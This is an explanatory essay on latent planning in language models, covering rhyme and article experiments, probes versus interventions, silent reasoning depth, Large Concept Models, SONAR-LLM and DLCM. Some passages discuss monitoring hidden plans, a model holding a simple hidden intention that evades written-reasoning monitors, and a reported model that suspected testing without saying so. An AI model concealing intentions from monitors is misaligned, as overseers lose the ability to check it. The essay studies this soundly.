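Choosing between "a" and "an" is probably the smallest case where the path does depend on the goal. Hanna and Ameisen prompted models with sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model can't reliably choose "an" over "a" without some representation of the noun. They tested five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

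All five models usually got "a" right, but "a" is the more common article, so a model can score well on those sentences by defaulting to it. On sentences that needed "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the 4B and 8B models did progressively better, and only the 14B model was reliable, with over 80 percent correct. The smaller models failed even though they could find the answer. In a parallel task about counting dogs, models below 14B could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

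In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the article, and they fed into features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set these planning features to zero in sentences where a model had succeeded, it chose "an" less often. When they multiplied the features by five in sentences where a model had failed, it chose "an" much more often. Boosting random features did not help. The interventions barely affected sentences that needed "a", which fits the idea that planning matters most where the model has to depart from its usual choice of "a".

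Planning features such as "accountant" raise the probability of "an" largely through other features, not directly. When the researchers boosted the planning features again while holding all the other features fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they seem to have the same mechanism in a less reliable form. When those models failed on "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded.

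The models did less well on couplets, where Hanna and Ameisen gave each model 985 first lines and let it write the second. The 14B model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, mostly with little sign of an early plan. Near the end of the second line, features that track the end of a line of verse activated, and the model then attended to the end of the first line and copied its rhyming sound.

To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those of another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is forward planning. If a model also planned backward, its new second line should lead more naturally to the new rhyme than the original line did. The researchers removed the last word from both versions and had the model complete each one while still steered towards the new rhyme. It reached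 the new rhyme about equally often from either version, so although steering had changed the earlier words in the line, those changes didn't make the rhyme any easier to reach.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the training method may be part of the reason. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still sees the correct "an" at the next step, so bad planning is penalized on only one token. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes. If they are right, latent planning should increase as developers do more reinforcement learning, though Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this.

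### Why the couplet studies disagree

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much more confident conclusion in *What's the Plan?*, published three months earlier. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called implicit planning a universal mechanism, present even in the smallest. They averaged a model's activations over many lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a first line. Except for a few that rhymed poorly to begin with, the models switched to the new rhyme nearly as often as they normally rhymed. The same method changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models.

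To test for backward planning, researchers took a finished second line, such as one ending "enduring every trick", and deleted its last word and the whole first line. If the model had written the line towards its rhyme, the remaining words should still lead to a word with that rhyme. In every model, the regenerated word had the right rhyme more often than chance.

I would not have expected both results from the same phenomenon, but the tests set different bars.

 

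Maar and colleagues tested whether a line's wording makes its rhyme more likely at all. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a steered line makes the new rhyme more likely than the original line does. They left the steering on during this comparison, which may have hidden a small contribution from the wording. A score above chance can also come from the last few words alone, since a line that has reached "in the" is already likely to end in "night". Hanna and Ameisen found features of this sort in the 14B model, in a small minority of couplets. Both sets of results are compatible with models that prepare a rhyme a few words ahead and rarely build a whole line around it.

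Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but at the line break it had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two of Google's open models. Steering at the last word may just change which word the model later rhymes with, much as editing the prompt would.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for planning by copying activations between runs. They ran the model on pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". Then they replaced the activations at one position in the first run with those from the second, and counted how often the couplet switched to the second run's rhyme.

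| Model | Switched after copying at the rhyme word | Switched after copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B used the line break as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. Around its thirtieth layer, the information that controls the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break, and five attention heads account for about 90 percent of the effect. The other models draw on the rhyme word throughout the second line, which is closer to retrieving information from the prompt than to storing a plan. Each figure is based on only five pairs of lines with 20 samples per pair, but the gap at the line break is very large.

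Size alone doesn't explain where a plan forms, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lacks the planning site that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model has. Very small models seem to lack it too. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) intervened at the line break to steer four open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters towards a new rhyme word. In one of them, the injected word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not as a refutation.

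### What a model holds at a paragraph break

A rhyme is a single word, while the planning units in this debate are supposed to represent sentences or paragraphs. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the next paragraph from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, at the blank line before that paragraph.

They used two decoders. The first copies the activations into a fresh run of the same model, with an otherwise empty prompt, and has the model generate text. The second uses a trained linear map to convert the activations into a 1,024-number vector for SONAR, a separate system that compresses passages into vectors and can turn those vectors back into text. For comparison, they also prompted the model with only the first few tokens of the real paragraph.

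| What the decoder had | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations, copied into a fresh run | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations, mapped to SONAR | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations therefore provided about as much information as the paragraph's first five tokens. Pochinkov and colleagues estimated the lookahead at 5 to 10 tokens overall, depending on the measure. This range describes how much information they recovered, and it doesn't mean that the model encodes the next ten words.

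Both methods recovered the subject of a paragraph more often than its details. When another language model graded the texts, 76 percent of the SONAR decodings were at least in a related field, but only 3 percent shared moderately specific details with the real paragraph. For the copied activations, the figures were 43 percent and 15 percent. Someone using these tools at the blank line before the third paragraph of the tenant's letter might learn that a demand about housing was coming, but would probably not learn of the fourteen-day deadline.

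Reading an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt worked even less well. The plans also seem to form late. In a test on Gemma 2 9B, text decoded just before a paragraph break had almost nothing to do with the next paragraph's topic (a similarity of 0.12), but similarity rose to 0.48 at the break itself. Someone inspecting the model during the first paragraph would therefore have found little about where the text was heading.

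Even the 76 percent figure may overstate how much the model plans. A paragraph's subject usually follows from the text before it, which the decoder with an empty prompt did not have. A decoder given activations that only summarised that text would easily do better. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open whether the model relies on the information they decoded.

### Why decodable information need not be a plan

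Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations) could predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

Ma and Rui's experiments show the same gap in real models. Besides copying activations, they trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. The probes worked in many of the models, and the signal grew with model size in all three families. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme was clearly readable at the line break, but replacing the activations there changed almost nothing, so someone relying on the probe would have reported a plan at a position the model hardly uses.

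A researcher can establish that a representation is a plan only by changing it and seeing whether the later text changes too. But Jacopin found that injecting a different feature could raise the measured effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times, while the injected word's probability was still under 1 percent. Results that depend on one hand-picked feature, including the original test with "green", therefore deserve some caution.

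### How many steps a model can plan silently

The couplets measure how far ahead a model plans. A plan can also be deep, meaning that each step depends on the one before. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured this depth with a puzzle that works like a road map. Several roads of equal length lead out from a hub, each through its own series of towns. The model is told which towns are neighbours and which town lies at the end of one road, and it must name the first town on that road. Nothing near the hub distinguishes the roads, so the model has to trace the connections, and it must do this without writing anything before it answers.

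Xu and colleagues trained each model on roads of a single length, so it couldn't work up from easy puzzles to hard ones, and scored only its final answer. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters reached a depth of three steps. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, which are thousands of times larger, reached five. GPT-5.4 reached seven, but from worked examples, because OpenAI doesn't allow outsiders to fine-tune it. The criterion was lenient, since a model passed a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing with at least one number of roads.

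Discovering the method seems harder for models than carrying it out. Models trained on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never got beyond guessing, but the best of those trained on shorter puzzles could solve ones of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles learned to take at least 15 steps without writing them out. The limit therefore applies to what models discover from final answers alone, and different training could raise it. When the researchers taught a model to write out its path, it solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

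Other evidence also suggests that silent reasoning is shallow in models of moderate size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on following one link and then retrieving a birth year from the text. Transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and most of that difference disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Claude 3.5 Haiku can do at least some two-step problems. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represented Texas internally before answering Austin, and when Lindsey and colleagues replaced that representation with one for California, it answered Sacramento.

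### Plans outside the planning unit

A model doesn't need a built-in planning unit for short plans. Models learn to choose an article to suit a coming noun, or a phrase to suit a coming rhyme, through ordinary training, and within the Qwen-3 family larger models do this better. This favours the bitter lesson, the view that general learning will find whatever structure it needs. A planning unit could still help with longer plans, where the evidence is much thinner because the paragraph experiments used small models and found little beyond the next paragraph's subject.

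The same findings complicate using a planning unit for safety, because adding one to a transformer doesn't remove the ordinary activations that already support latent plans. The training loss rewards correct tokens wherever the information came from. A sentence-level unit in the tenant's letter might decode to "ask for a repair within fourteen days" while the decision to mention the housing office is represented elsewhere in the network. The unit could even encode the plan accurately without the model using it, as happens at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B.

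Developers can check for this with the methods from the couplet studies. They can change the unit's contents and see whether the text changes to match, and they can blank the unit and see how much planning remains. A unit that decodes into sensible sentences but fails these tests offers little assurance.

Xu and colleagues think the depth ceiling supports monitoring written reasoning, because a model that can't do a long calculation silently has to write it down. That gives some protection against elaborate hidden schemes, but much less against a simple hidden intention, such as leaving the housing office out of the letter, which might take only a step or two.

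### Reading plans after training

If ordinary models already hold plans, developers could leave the architecture alone and build better tools for reading the models. The most direct attempt so far is Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues' *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The versions they evaluated recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

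Researchers tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the carrot couplet. At the line break, the English description of the model's activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". An inspector could therefore read and edit a latent plan in English, even though the model has no built-in planning unit.

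The steering worked only about half the time, however, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The descriptions also include false details. A description of a text about a historical dynasty, for example, might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Anthropic has found the method useful enough for audits before release, where it revealed that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested but did not write this in its output.

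Other post-hoc tools also explain only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In July 2026, Anthropic described the J-space, a set of internal patterns linked to words that Claude relies on for some silent reasoning. Researchers can read these patterns, but most of what Claude does, including fluent writing, doesn't involve them. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning.

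Post-hoc reading doesn't reduce the model's performance, but the describing network is as large as the model it describes, and developers would presumably have to train or update it for each new release. Hanna and Ameisen note that few open tools of this kind exist for large models, and they call monitoring latent plans with feature circuits a significant technical challenge.

With these tools, a developer can already learn the rough subject of the next paragraph from an ordinary model. To justify a capability tax, a built-in planning unit therefore has to provide reliable details and some assurance that important plans don't bypass it. Making the unit readable isn't enough to provide that assurance. The design also has to restrict the other routes by which information reaches the output, and those restrictions are likely to cause much of the tax.

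## Large Concept Models: predicting one sentence at a time

In December 2024, Meta's research lab released a design that closes most of the routes by which information can bypass a planning unit, though that wasn't its purpose. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) trained a language model that works with sentence vectors, which they call "concepts", instead of tokens. The model reads a sequence of these vectors and predicts the next one. A separate decoder then turns the predicted vector into words without seeing any of the earlier text.

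"Large Concept Models" defends the design as a way to plan. It gives the example of a researcher preparing a fifteen-minute talk, who settles on a flow of ideas beforehand and finds the exact words while speaking. The paper accepts that ordinary models may learn this hierarchy of ideas and words implicitly, but argues that a model with an explicit one should write more coherent long texts. This is close to what Sutton warned against, which was building researchers' ideas of how people think into AI systems.

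### From sentences to vectors and back

A Large Concept Model, or LCM, writes in four steps:

1. A segmenter cuts the text so far into sentences and splits any that run past a length limit.
2. SONAR, the text-to-vector system that Pochinkov and colleagues used, encodes each sentence as a vector.
3. The LCM reads these vectors in order and predicts the vector of the next sentence.
4. SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into text.

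The LCM then adds the new vector to the sequence and repeats step 3. It stops when it predicts a vector close enough to the one for "End of text."

*SONAR* (2023) started with a translation model that had a 24-layer encoder and a 24-layer decoder, and compressed the encoder's output into one fixed-size vector. The model was then trained to translate and reconstruct sentences from that vector alone. Sentences with the same meaning therefore get similar vectors in any of 200 languages. Meta kept the encoder and decoder frozen, so training the LCM changed only step 3.

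### Why regression gave way to diffusion

The obvious way to train step 3 is regression. The model outputs one vector, and training lowers its squared distance from the true one:

$$L = \lVert \hat{x}_n - x_n \rVert^2$$

Many sentences could come next. After "The boiler failed on 3 November", the tenant might write "I rang you that evening" or "We have had no heating since". The vector with the lowest expected squared distance is the probability-weighted average of the plausible continuations, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

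Meta's results fit this explanation. On web text, the regression model's vectors were closer to the true ones than a diffusion model's were (a distance of 0.204 against 0.265). But when Barrault and colleagues decoded the vectors into text and encoded that text again, both models' vectors were 0.261 from the true ones. After fine-tuning on stories, the regression model scored 0.482 out of 1 for coherence, while the two diffusion models scored 0.938 and 0.968.

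Diffusion is the method behind many image generators. During training, the program mixes the true vector x with random noise ε, and the model learns to recover x from the mixture and the earlier sentences c:

$$x^{t} = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \varepsilon, \qquad L = \lVert x - \mu(x^{t}, t, c) \rVert^2$$

Here t is the noise level, and α and σ set the proportions of the mixture. To write a sentence, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over 40 steps. The first guess is still roughly an average. As the vector moves towards one plausible sentence, fewer continuations remain compatible with it, and the guess becomes more specific. Different starting noise leads to different sentences, much as ordinary models vary when they sample tokens.

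Meta also tried replacing the continuous vectors with combinations of entries from fixed codebooks. These models beat regression but did worse than diffusion.

### How it compares with token models

Researchers compare most readable designs with ordinary models by loss per token or by a compute multiplier. Neither measure works for an LCM trained by diffusion, because it gives no explicit probability for a text. Researchers can only compare it with an ordinary model by scoring the finished text.

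In the smaller and cleaner comparison, Meta trained LCMs with 1.6 billion parameters and an ordinary Llama-style model with 1.4 billion on the same web text, then fine-tuned them all on the same stories. The token model scored 34.88 on Rouge-L, which measures how much wording a text shares with a reference version, and the best LCM scored 33.64. The token model was also slightly more coherent, with a score of 0.984. The LCM seems to lose only a little capability, but it also relied on a pretrained encoder and decoder.

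Meta then trained a seven-billion-parameter LCM on 2.7 trillion tokens of text, or about 142 billion sentences, and compared it with instruction-tuned models of similar size. Fluency in the table is a classifier's average estimate of the probability that a sentence is acceptable English.

| Task | Rouge-L, LCM | Rouge-L, Llama-3.1-8B | Fluency, LCM | Fluency, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise CNN DailyMail articles | 36.47 | 34.97 | 0.767 | 0.973 |
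| Summarise XSum articles | 23.71 | 20.35 | 0.683 | 0.941 |
| Cut long documents to a tenth | 29.38 | 42.85 | 0.791 | 0.907 |
| Expand CNN DailyMail summaries | 30.85 | 37.76 | 0.474 | 0.844 |
| Expand XSum summaries | 23.82 | 28.84 | 0.603 | 0.898 |

The LCM matched the reference summaries of news articles better than Llama did and copied less of the source, but it scored lower on fluency throughout. Barrault and colleagues suspect that the automatic scorers are biased towards the style of ordinary language models, because the human-written CNN DailyMail summaries also scored lower on fluency than Llama's, at 0.850. That bias can't explain the LCM's lower fluency score on XSum, where the human summaries scored 0.987, higher than every model's.

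The LCM lost clearly on long documents and on expansion, the tasks where an explicit hierarchy should have helped most. Llama's expansions were longer, which may have increased their overlap with the original articles. But Mistral-7B's expansions of the CNN DailyMail summaries scored 34.24 and were about as long as the LCM's. Llama-3.1-8B had also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as the LCM, so these results don't separate the effects of design and training. Meta suggests that Llama may have seen some of the long test documents before.

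The multilingual result is the best argument for the design. Meta trained the LCM only on English and tested it on news summaries in 42 languages. It scored above 20 on Rouge-L in several languages with little available training text, including Burmese, Hausa and Welsh, and 30.4 in Vietnamese. Across the six tested languages that Llama officially supports, the LCM averaged 20.2 and Llama 19.7. English accounts for nearly all of that lead (23.5 against 20.7), and both models average about 19.5 on the other five. SONAR had already learned all these languages from translations, and the LCM kept that knowledge usable.

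### A plan for each paragraph

An ordinary LCM predicts only the next sentence. In its most direct test of planning, Meta added a unit for the whole next paragraph. Barrault and colleagues imagine a separate planning model predicting these paragraph units, but their experiment used a single model, which they call a Large Planning Concept Model, to predict both the units and the sentences.

The researchers first split the training documents into paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a short description of each paragraph's topic, and SONAR encoded the description as a single vector, the plan concept. A special vector, the break concept, marked the end of each paragraph. The model learned to predict plan and break concepts along with the ordinary sentences. When generating text, it writes a few sentences, then a break, then a plan for what comes next, and then the sentences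 that are meant to follow that plan.

In the tenant's letter, the model would finish the paragraph about the ignored requests, predict a break, and then predict a vector that might decode to "demand for a repair by a deadline". An inspector could read this explicit plan before the model started writing the next paragraph.

The training data contained about 320 million paragraphs, or 30 billion tokens. As a baseline, Meta trained an LCM of the same size on the same documents for the same number of steps, but without breaks or plans. Both models then wrote stories. With the plans and breaks removed, Llama-3.1-8B rated the stories' coherence from 0 to 5. The planning model averaged 2.82 and the baseline 2.74.

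The difference is statistically significant at the 99.9 percent level, but it is very small. The spread of scores was 0.62 for the planning model and 0.70 for the baseline. If those figures are standard deviations, the gain is about an eighth of a standard deviation, and a random story from the planning model would score higher than a random story from the baseline about 53 percent of the time.

The judge was also unreliable. On an existing set of human coherence ratings, its agreement with people had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Krippendorff suggests at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Random errors by the judge would tend to hide a real benefit, so the true effect could be larger than 0.08. Bias is a bigger worry, since the same Llama model wrote the plans used in training and judged the results. It may give higher scores to stories organised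 the way it would organise them.

Even a real gain might not come from planning. Llama's topic descriptions gave the planning model extra training material from a stronger system, and the baseline had nothing equivalent. Training a third model on descriptions shuffled between documents would help separate the effect of planning from the effect of the extra material.

The experiment also had no token-level baseline. An ordinary transformer could learn to write the same topic descriptions as plain text before each paragraph, and it might gain as much or more. In Meta's earlier comparison, the small token model was already more coherent than the LCMs, so the plans may only have recovered some of the coherence lost by using sentence vectors. The reported results also don't show whether changing a plan, say from "demand for a repair" to "thanks for a quick repair", changes the paragraph.

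### Training through the decoder

A group led from the Russian institute AIRI found a way to bring back the ordinary loss. In August 2025 Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, kept the prediction of sentence vectors but dropped diffusion. Their model predicts a vector, the frozen SONAR decoder tries to write the true next sentence from it, and the loss is the decoder's penalty on each token:

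$$L = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \log p_{\mathrm{dec}}(s_{t,i} \mid \hat{e}_t,\, s_{t,<i})$$

Here ê is the predicted vector for sentence t, and s with subscripts t and i is that sentence's i-th token. AIRI explains that the decoder also receives the correct earlier tokens of the same sentence during training. The error signal passes back through the frozen decoder and adjusts only the model that predicted the vector. Training therefore rewards vectors that decode to the right words and no longer rewards closeness to the target vector in itself. The model also needs only one pass per sentence, while Meta's needs 40.

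Dragunov and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 39 to 900 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories. GPT-4o graded 512 stories from each model for grammar, creativity, consistency and plot. The ordinary token model clearly did best, and SONAR-LLM came second, ahead of both the regression and diffusion LCMs. On measures of overlap with the true next sentence, SONAR-LLM roughly matched the token model.

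One of its sample stories shows the kind of mistake that remains. A girl called Lily puts a cake in the oven, and when it is done she takes it out of the house rather than the oven. The decoder had no access to the earlier text about the oven, so any information it needed from that text had to be in the vector. Ordinary models make such mistakes too, so a single example proves little.

To test summarization, the researchers trained larger models with 1.3 billion parameters on a broader mix of text. On XSum, where rephrasing helps, SONAR-LLM scored 19.3 on Rouge-L and the token model scored 18.9 at best. On CNN DailyMail, where copying phrases helps, SONAR-LLM scored 16.0 and the token model 18.7. The diffusion LCM scored 12.0 on XSum and 10.2 on CNN DailyMail.

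### What the scaling fits can show

Dragunov and colleagues also fitted curves of loss against model size, with an exponent and a floor as in the curves for compute. These values come from the first version of their paper, and a later revision with three training runs per model changed them noticeably.

| | Exponent, first version | Exponent, revision | Floor, first version | Floor, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
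| Token model | 0.791 | 0.724 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| SONAR-LLM | 0.569 | 0.596 | 1.73 | 1.70 |

At first sight, the sentence model has both of the disadvantages that grow with scale, a lower exponent and a higher floor.

The floors may not be comparable, however, because the losses are measured per token and the models may use different tokenizers. SONAR-LLM's loss uses the tokens of SONAR's multilingual decoder. Dragunov and colleagues say that the baseline uses the Llama 3 architecture but don't name its tokenizer. If two tokenizers split the same story into 200 and 240 tokens, a total loss of 300 is 1.50 per token with the first and 1.25 with the second, even though both models predicted the story equally well. Reporting the loss per character would remove this problem. A higher floor for SONAR-LLM would be unsurprising, since its decoder receives only one vector and the current sentence, but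 the size of the gap is unknown.

A different tokenizer would change the exponents much less, because multiplying every loss by a constant doesn't affect the exponent. The parameter counts are a bigger problem, because the token model's sizes include its embedding tables, which store a vector for each token, while SONAR-LLM's trainable sizes exclude them. The token models therefore grow 23-fold from smallest to largest and the sentence models 64-fold, although their main layers are the same. If the fits use these counts, as the published plot of the losses does, counting only the main layers of both would lower the token model's exponent to roughly 0.60 in the first version and 0.55 in the revision. SONAR-LLM's exponents are 0.57 and 0.60 respectively, so the apparent difference in scaling would largely disappear.

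We also can't infer much about large models from the curves. Each has three adjustable numbers fitted to only five points, so the close fit the researchers report isn't strong evidence. By the first version's figures, the largest token model was already within about 0.03 of its floor, and the largest SONAR-LLM within about 0.02. TinyStories is so simple that a 900-million-parameter model has almost nothing left to learn from it. Models of real text must also handle rare facts, exact names and arguments that run for pages. We can't tell from these experiments whether the disadvantage of sentence vectors on such text grows or shrinks as models get larger.

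The efficiency claim also depends on sentence length. In a theoretical count for a 600-million-parameter model, SONAR-LLM needs fewer operations than a token model once the text reaches about 4,096 tokens. For shorter texts, such as a 300-token letter, the token model needs fewer. SONAR-LLM processes a few vectors where the token model processes many tokens, so its saving grows with length. But the calculation assumes sentences of 60 tokens. Meta's training data averaged about 19, which would mean roughly three times as many vectors and probably a later crossover.

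### Reading the vector

Decoding an LCM's predicted vector gives an inspector the complete next sentence, in any of SONAR's 200 languages. This is a longer and much more exact preview than the 5 to 10 tokens of lookahead that Pochinkov and colleagues recovered from an ordinary model. But it is also the sentence the user is about to read, so a monitoring program can get the same advance notice from an ordinary model by holding back each sentence until the model has finished it.

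The LCM's stronger advantage is its bottleneck, because SONAR's decoder receives the sentence vector but none of the LCM's other activations. The model can't mention the housing office in the next sentence unless something in that vector leads to it. This meets the requirement that important content not bypass the planning unit, but only for one sentence. If the LCM's closing threat is already determined while it writes the first paragraph, that information is in ordinary hidden activations, which are as hard to interpret as any other transformer's. The plan concept could reveal it if later work showed that the plan controls the paragraph.

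Decoded text may also leave out part of what the vector holds. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) blended the SONAR vectors of "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library". With a quarter of the second mixed in, the vector still decoded to exactly the first sentence. Different vectors can therefore decode to the same text, and the LCM adds its predicted vector to the context without first converting it to text. In principle, later sentences could depend on information in the vector that the decoded text doesn't show, though nobody has demonstrated this in an LCM. A developer could guard against it by decoding each sentence and encoding it again before the model continues, which would take more computation.

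Errors in the other direction are better documented. Barrault and colleagues found that small changes to some vectors drastically changed the decoded sentence. The most fragile five percent typically came from links, references, identification codes and numbers. A slightly wrong vector for the tenant's letter would probably still decode to the same general demand, but "3 November" and "fourteen days" would be more likely to change.

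In the revision of SONAR-LLM, Dragunov and colleagues trained the decoder as well as the predictor. Summaries did not improve, but exact recall of codes and numbers from long texts nearly doubled, which addresses a serious weakness. However, training the decoder may let the vectors drift from their original meanings, and an inspector would then need the model's own decoder to read them.

### What came after the 7B model

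Meta doesn't seem to have published a larger text model of the same design. Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026), in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, extended the diffusion LCM to images and video instead. The extended model was competitive with other vision-language models on captioning and question answering, and outperformed them in 61 of the 62 languages tested.

Qiu and colleagues also had early access to a much improved version of SONAR. The original's vectors are concentrated in a small region, which may be one reason small errors matter so much. The new version spreads them out, but Qiu and colleagues had to keep the old one for their language model because the LCM had been trained to predict the old vectors. Freezing an encoder reduces training at first, but replacing it later means retraining everything built on it.

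Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, who built the new encoder, later stopped predicting sentence vectors as output. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes their model Spectrum, which reads a document as sentence vectors but writes its answer token by token, using Llama 3.2 3B. Spectrum scored 61.9 percent on a multilingual reading test, compared with 53.0 percent for that Llama model alone, and needed far fewer operations on long documents. In an earlier test, before the researchers fine-tuned Llama itself, Spectrum did somewhat worse than Llama in English.

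The new vectors hold far more detail, enough for a version of Spectrum to reconstruct long articles almost word for word. Meta kept the parts of the design that helped with languages and long inputs, but little remains that would help an inspector. The vectors now represent a document that anyone could already read, and the plan for the answer is back in Llama's hidden activations.

Barrault and colleagues anticipated some of these difficulties. They wrote that diffusion struggles with text because sentences remain discrete objects even after encoding. They also doubted that a sentence is the right unit, since a long one can hold several ideas and almost every sentence in a large corpus is unique, which gives the model few repeated examples to learn from. Other researchers also predict units larger than a token, but let training shape those units. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026),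 for instance, describes a model that predicts the content of token groups as blends of entries from a learned codebook, because direct regression could produce arbitrary vectors.

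## Models that learn their own units: DLCM, ConceptMoE and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Meta fixed the sentence as the unit of its Large Concept Models, though its own researchers doubted the choice. A designer can instead keep the higher level of processing and let training determine where each unit begins and what it contains. This is more consistent with Sutton's advice. Hierarchy may also save compute, because the model does most of its processing on a shorter sequence. A developer could adopt it for that reason alone, without caring whether anyone can read the units.

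### How DLCM groups tokens

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Large Concept Models*, describe a ByteDance model, DLCM, whose "concepts" are runs of consecutive tokens of varying length. It still writes one token at a time, in four steps:

1. A ten-layer encoder reads the tokens and gives each one a vector.
2. A boundary detector compares neighbouring vectors and starts a new span wherever they differ enough.
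3. The program averages the vectors in each span into one concept vector, and a large 16-layer transformer processes this shorter sequence.
4. A six-layer decoder combines the results with the encoder's token vectors and predicts the next token.

The detector in step 2 computes

$$p_t = \frac{1-\cos(q_{t-1},\,k_t)}{2}$$

where q and k are learned projections of the vectors for the previous token and the current one. If the two point the same way, p is 0, and if they point in opposite directions it is 1. A new span starts when p reaches 0.5. An extra term in the training loss holds the average span near a target, which was four tokens in the main experiment. The term applies to a whole batch of text, so spans can be longer in one document and shorter in another.

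With a target of eight tokens, the detector cut one sentence at a natural pause, between "It's funny how something" and "so simple can have so many variables". But it also cut "was fine, but a" from "bit boring", and few people would call either piece a concept.

Training on data determines where the boundaries between units fall, but designers still have to enforce how coarse the units are, because training tends to reduce compression. In one test on sequences of 8,192 tokens, a learned detector first produced about 2,000 spans, but the number later rose to about 4,300, or fewer than two tokens per span. A fixed similarity rule stayed near 2,000. Qu and colleagues explain that merging tokens loses detail, and the prediction loss penalizes this more strongly than the extra term rewards compression.

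### What DLCM gained, and at what compute

According to the conference abstract of *Dynamic Large Concept Models*, DLCM needs about 34 percent less inference compute and gains 2.69 percent on average across 12 benchmarks. The full paper does not support either figure well.

The baseline is a Llama-style transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the same trillion tokens as DLCM, which has 2.3 billion parameters. The full paper reports the same gain at matched inference compute, so the comparison can't also be at 34 percent less compute. The published layer sizes suggest that compute was matched. DLCM's concept layers hold about 1.36 billion weights but run once per four tokens, which averages 340 million per token. Its token-level layers add about 566 million, for a total of 906 million, the same as the baseline's 32 layers. The 34 percent probably describes the saving against an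 ordinary model of DLCM's size, since the paper also plots savings against baselines of several sizes.

DLCM's 12 published scores average 42.2, not the 43.9 that Qu and colleagues report. The baseline's reported average of 41.2 is correct, so the gain is about 1.0 point. On four of the tests, including MMLU, both models scored roughly what guessing would give. DLCM gained most on commonsense and science questions (3.0 points on OpenBookQA) and scored below the baseline on two tests of close reading, BoolQ and RACE.

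DLCM's one-point gain at equal compute could come from its extra capacity to store knowledge, since it had nearly twice as many weights. A separate comparison, in which both models used the same 1.3-billion-parameter backbone, gives some support to allocating compute unevenly. The concept model was better at predicting the first few tokens of each span and sometimes worse in the middle, as expected if its computation is concentrated where new content starts.

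Neither result is evidence of planning. DLCM's training rewards correct next tokens and a steady span length, but not concept vectors that describe upcoming text. Each vector starts as an average of tokens the model has already read, so it is doubtful that it counts as a planning unit.

### A scaling law with compression in it

Qu and colleagues also fitted a scaling law that separates the two levels of the model:

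$$L = E_0 + \frac{A_{\text{token}}}{(N(1-P)+t_1)^{\delta_1}} + \frac{A_{\text{concept}}\,R^{\gamma}}{(NP+t_2)^{\delta_2}} + \frac{A_{\text{data}}}{(D+t_3)^{\alpha}}$$

N is the number of parameters, P the share of them in the concept layers, R the average number of tokens per concept, and D the amount of training text. The three t's are fitted constants. The second term shrinks as the token-level layers grow, the third as the concept layers grow, and the last as the training text grows. Compression affects the formula only through R, and it makes the concept layers less effective.

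The law helps a developer divide a fixed budget. If γ were half of δ₂, for example, fourfold compression would be worthwhile, because the concept layers would perform like layers half their size while doing a quarter of the computation per token.

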